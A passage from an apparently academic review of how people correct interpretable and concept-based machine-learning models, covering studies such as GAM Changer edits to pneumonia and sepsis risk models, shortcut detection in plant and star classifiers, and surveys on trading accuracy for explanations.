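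Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) let people make lasting corrections to concept-based models. They trained the models on images in which certain things appeared together, then tested them on images in which those things did not. People removed the concepts that they thought were leading the model to wrong answers. This worked better than removing concepts at random and almost as well as retraining or an automatic search for the best removals. The result supports the case for readable heads more strongly than the slider studies do, because people found a faulty reason in the list of concepts and deleting it improved the model for later cases.

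### People against simulated users

Only one of these studies tested real and simulated users on the same task. In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning* (Tegen, Davidsson and Persson, 2023), 18 volunteers taught a classifier to distinguish cats from dogs. The pictures arrived in a stream, with one, three, six or nine on the screen at once, and people had about four seconds for each set. The researchers also ran the same sequences with a simulated user who was always right.

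With one or three pictures at a time, people trained the classifier about as well as the simulated user did. With six, they were slower to reach a good result but had nearly caught up by the end. With nine, they had less than half a second per picture and were still clearly behind at the end. Their feedback also became less accurate.

The design of the interface explains part of the gap. Once the classifier had seen enough examples, it marked its guess for each picture in advance. If the user left a guess unchanged, the software trained on it as her answer. A user who ran out of time therefore confirmed any errors she hadn't reached. A bank that counts each unchallenged decision as a correct label would likewise train its model on errors that its clerks were too busy to catch.

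Tegen and colleagues also tested a version that showed only the pictures the classifier was uncertain about, on average 62% of all pictures. This helped when there were six or nine streams of pictures, because people could concentrate on the likely errors. The classifier correctly labelled 85% of the hidden pictures and 64% of those shown. However, everyone used this version after the one that showed every picture, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

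The classifier learned from simple labels, the easiest kind of feedback to give. Correcting explanations or concepts requires more judgement, and people may make larger errors in it even without time pressure. People in several of these studies also often corrected nothing, a problem that doesn't arise with simulated users. Five of the 12 dermatologists and 29 of the 52 players who had sliders never moved one.

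### No common task

None of these studies gave comparable groups a white-box, a concept-based and a black-box model for the same task. Their results can't be compared directly because the studies measured different outcomes. Kulesza and colleagues measured how good a classifier people could build in half an hour, Pesenti and colleagues how accurately people could place a box, and Furby and colleagues how well people decided with a model whose weights stayed the same. EluciDebug's users also worked with ten to a few dozen words about familiar sports, while the dermatologists judged 22 clinical signs in a single photograph. If one group corrected its model more successfully than the other, the task could explain the difference as easily as the class of model.

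## Case reports and surveys of what users prefer

Case reports cover people who corrected a model they wanted to use in their own work, whereas the people in these experiments corrected models that researchers had prepared, usually in a single session. Case reports can't show which class of model has the fewest faults, because they leave out faults that nobody noticed, which are probably most common in models that are hard to read.

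### Asthma and pneumonia

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. The records did show this pattern, probably because hospitals treated patients with asthma sooner and more intensively, so more of them survived. But a hospital that used the model to choose whom to admit might send these patients home without the treatment that had made their risk look low.

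An accuracy test would not have revealed the fault, because the test records contain the same pattern. Someone had to see the model's asthma term and recognize that it made no medical sense. Caruana and colleagues recall that a rule-learning program had found the same pattern in the 1990s. The researchers on that project decided not to use a neural network on patients, although it was more accurate, because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

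*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how a physician and three researchers corrected the pneumonia model with GAM Changer, a program that draws the curves of an additive model and lets people drag, flatten, smooth or delete parts of a curve. The four discussed the changes on a video call, and one of the researchers made them.

The model converts the total of its terms into a probability:

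risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose asthma contributes −0.4 and a patient's total is −2, giving a risk of 12%. Deleting the contribution raises the total to −1.6 and the risk to 17%. For a sicker patient with asthma and a total of 0, the risk rises from 50% to 60%. The predicted odds of death rise by the same factor, about 1.5, for every patient with asthma, and the predictions for everyone else stay the same.

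The deletion treats asthma as neutral. Wang and colleagues call this conservative because asthma may increase the risk, and they would need further experiments to find out. The edit may also be incomplete, because the model has ten terms that each depend on two inputs, and asthma still affects the prediction if any of those terms includes it.

### Safeguards and their limits

The team also edited the curve for age. The predicted risk had fallen sharply for patients over 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. The team had no good evidence that these patients were safer, so it gave them the same risk as slightly younger patients.

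GAM Changer recalculates accuracy after every edit. Users can see accuracy for all patients in a validation sample, for the patients the edit affects, or for a group such as women. In this case, overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two patients in the sample of 5,000. But the edit affected only 28 patients, so those two were 7% of the patients affected. The program also compares the affected patients with the rest, which showed that a disproportionate number of those affected were women.

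Users can undo any edit, record their reasons and return to an earlier version, and they must confirm all edits before saving the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards don't rule out biased or malicious changes. A justified edit can also appear to reduce accuracy, as with the bank's past records, because the validation sample still contains the old pattern.

In a second project, a physician on the team edited a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, based on the records of 26,564 children. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip so that it wouldn't make sick children look healthier than they were. The team decided not to draw a straight line through the scores for breathing rate, because that would have erased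 a plateau typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who rarely need sepsis treatment.

The physician also assigned a high risk to very low blood pressure, even though the lowest readings were probably errors, because false alarms seemed safer than missed cases. Wang and colleagues say they might edit a prostate cancer screening model in the opposite direction, since false alarms do more harm there. Such edits reflect a doctor's priorities as well as medical knowledge. The model's target was treatment, not sepsis itself, so accuracy on these records couldn't show whether the edits brought the scores closer to the children's real risk. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but had not yet measured any effect on patients.

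### Diseased leaves and their background

*Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Reasons by Interacting with Their Explanations* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known correction of a black box in scientific work. The researchers trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves with a fungal disease. Heat maps showed that a network relied partly on the nutrient medium around the leaf, which plant experts could see was not a sign of the disease. The researchers retrained the network with the "right for the right reasons" penalty on everything outside the leaf, and its heat maps shifted to the leaf tissue.

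A network that relies on the background is useless to the biologists even if it is accurate, because they learn nothing about the disease from it. This fault was unusually easy to correct because the experts could give one instruction for every picture, to ignore everything outside the leaf, without working out how the network used the medium. However, Friedrich and colleagues' explainers gave conflicting results, so a better heat map doesn't prove that the network has stopped using the background. A stronger test would be to try the network on leaves photographed on a different medium.

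### Three ways to classify variable stars

The most detailed recent project on concept-based models is in astronomy. In *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3*, Yin (2026) used data from the Gaia space telescope's catalogue to sort 18,000 stars of varying brightness into six types. Yin chose 12 named quantities as concepts, including a star's colour, its period and several measures of the shape of its brightness curve.

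Yin compares three types of classifier. A feature-based classifier, such as a random forest (hundreds of decision trees that vote), takes the 12 quantities as ordinary inputs. A concept-constrained classifier is also given these quantities, but treats them as a concept layer and passes them to a small neural network. A full concept bottleneck model must first predict the quantities from the star's brightness measurements.

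| Model | What it receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | The 12 quantities | 99.8% |
| Ordinary neural network | The 12 quantities | 95.8% |
| Concept-constrained network | The 12 quantities | 94.4% |
| Logistic regression | The 12 quantities | 91.7% |
| Full concept bottleneck model | Brightness curve, period, colour and mean brightness | 92.9%, on 2,500 stars |

Most of the 5.4-point gap between the forest and the concept-constrained network seems to come from using a small neural network instead of trees, since an ordinary network without a bottleneck also trails the forest by 4.0 points. Yin attributes the gap to the bottleneck. The gap would also matter less in practice, as Yin estimates a difference of 1.6 points on F1 if the six types were as common in the test as they are in the catalogue.

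Yin claims that the concept-constrained network makes up for its lower accuracy by guaranteeing that it uses only named quantities and by letting people correct them. The forest offers both too, since its only inputs are the same 12 quantities and an astronomer can change one and run it again. Yin concedes that correcting a concept in this setting is mathematically equivalent to changing an input. The network also isn't easier to read than the forest in the usual sense, because its head has two hidden layers. Of the models in the table, only the logistic regression has weights a person can read.

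Yin also found a shortcut in the data. The catalogue lacked three of the shape measures for half of the stars, all from three of the six types. Yin had filled the gaps with constants, so the model could use them to identify stars as belonging to one of those types. When Yin replaced the constants with random values, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Another shortcut remained, because the measure of how reliable the period is had a default value of 5.0 for every star of the same three types. A feature with a clear physical name can therefore still be a shortcut, since an astronomer who reads "5.0" has no reason to suspect that it stands for a missing value.

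Only the results for the full bottleneck model show what happens when someone corrects predicted concepts. Yin added random noise to the concepts, which lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 52.7%, and then replaced them all with the true values, which raised it to 68.5%. Yin reports that this recovered 73.7% of the lost accuracy, but that figure is 68.5 divided by 92.9. The model regained 15.8 of the 40.2 points lost, or 39%. An astronomer who entered every true value would therefore get accuracy 24 points lower than one who accepted the predicted concepts. Yin attributes this to the head being fitted to the values the network produces, which differ from the physical ones.

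Yin also examined 157 stars that the concept-constrained network had misclassified. Changing one or two concept values corrected the classification of 58 of them, but the new values were the averages for the star's true type. An astronomer who didn't know the type would have to measure the star again, and might find that the unusual value was right.

On stars from a second survey, OGLE, the concept-constrained network was right 17.5% of the time, about as often as guessing, and the forest 43.8%. Yin compared the two surveys one concept at a time and identified the quantities that had changed most, including the reliability measure, which the surveys define differently. The same comparison would work for the forest's inputs. Replacing the three worst quantities didn't fix the network, whose accuracy stayed at about 17%. After further training on OGLE, the forest reached 96.3% and the network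 53.3%. No astronomer took part in any of the correction tests.

### Prototypes for medical images

In medicine, the proposals for interactive prototype networks go further than the evidence supports. In *Explainable Interactive Machine Learning*, Parise and Mac Namee plan a system in which a specialist accepts or rejects image patches that the network has chosen as typical of a disease. The specialist could also edit rules such as "if patches A and B are present and C is absent, predict this class". The system would leave rejected patches out of its explanations, which would make them easier to read but less complete, because the network could still use those patches. For example, it could still rely on a rejected patch that showed a label on the x-ray instead of the lung.

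Their only experiment so far tested which images to label first, with a program supplying the labels. On chest x-rays, a large network reached 87.8% accuracy when the software chose images that were hard for the network to classify, and 79.8% when it chose at random. Choosing images this way may save a radiologist some labelling, but the experiment doesn't show whether she could find a bad prototype or whether rejecting one would improve a diagnosis.

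### How much accuracy people would give up

Kim and colleagues asked participants in their studies of image classifiers how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they chose it over the model with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 points for self-driving cars. Based on the figure for birds, they would have accepted the 2.4-point gap that Koh and colleagues measured on birds in exchange for explanations, but not the 14-point gap in Galliamov and colleagues' comparison.

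However, the question was about having an explanation, not about the class of model. One of the systems was an ordinary network with heat maps, which did not reduce its accuracy. The value of a percentage point also depends on the starting accuracy. An increase of 10.9 points removes more than half of the errors of a model that is 80% accurate, but only about a quarter of the errors of one that is 60% accurate. People may also overestimate the benefit of the explanations they would give up accuracy for, since participants in the same project accepted more than half of the wrong predictions when they saw explanations.

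Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, asked people to choose between a readable rule and a black box for individual predictions about income, credit and repeat offending. The 154 participants, mostly students of computer science or business, saw the estimated accuracy of both. Pan and colleagues measured the loss relative to the black box:

relative loss = (accuracy of the black box − accuracy of the rule) / accuracy of the black box

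About 80% of participants chose the rule when the loss in accuracy was 4% or less. At 5%, the share fell by about another 20 points, but at least 30% chose the rule even at a loss of 25%. For a black box that gets 850 of 1,000 loan decisions right, a 4% loss means 34 more errors and a 25% loss means about 213. These errors did not affect the participants, and a bank's managers or refused applicants might choose differently.

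Pan and colleagues conclude that users should make this choice themselves, one case at a time. Their method trains a list of rules to work alongside a black box, starting with the rules that lose the least accuracy. In an example on juvenile delinquency, the first rule covers 84% of the children and is as accurate for them as the black box. Using rules for everyone would lower overall accuracy by about 1.1 points, and almost half of that loss comes from the last rule, which covers fewer than 3% of the children. An organisation could therefore use readable rules for most cases and keep the black box for the rest.

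The first rule also shows why it helps to read a model before trusting its accuracy. As printed, it applies to children who say someone has attacked them with a weapon. That can hardly be true of most children, so the answers are probably coded in reverse.

Neither survey asked what people would give up to be able to correct a model. The closest evidence comes from seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, but Wang and colleagues had recruited them through the website of a software library for additive models, and all had built such models at work. Most already corrected their models in cruder ways, such as removing inputs whose curves looked wrong. Two had to remove odd patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants.

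The seven participants disagreed about what to correct. The loan model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than applicants with slightly more. Five thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One argued that other inputs already covered inexperience, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth was unwilling to change it without asking finance experts. A bank that lets its staff edit a scorecard would have to decide who has the final say in such cases.
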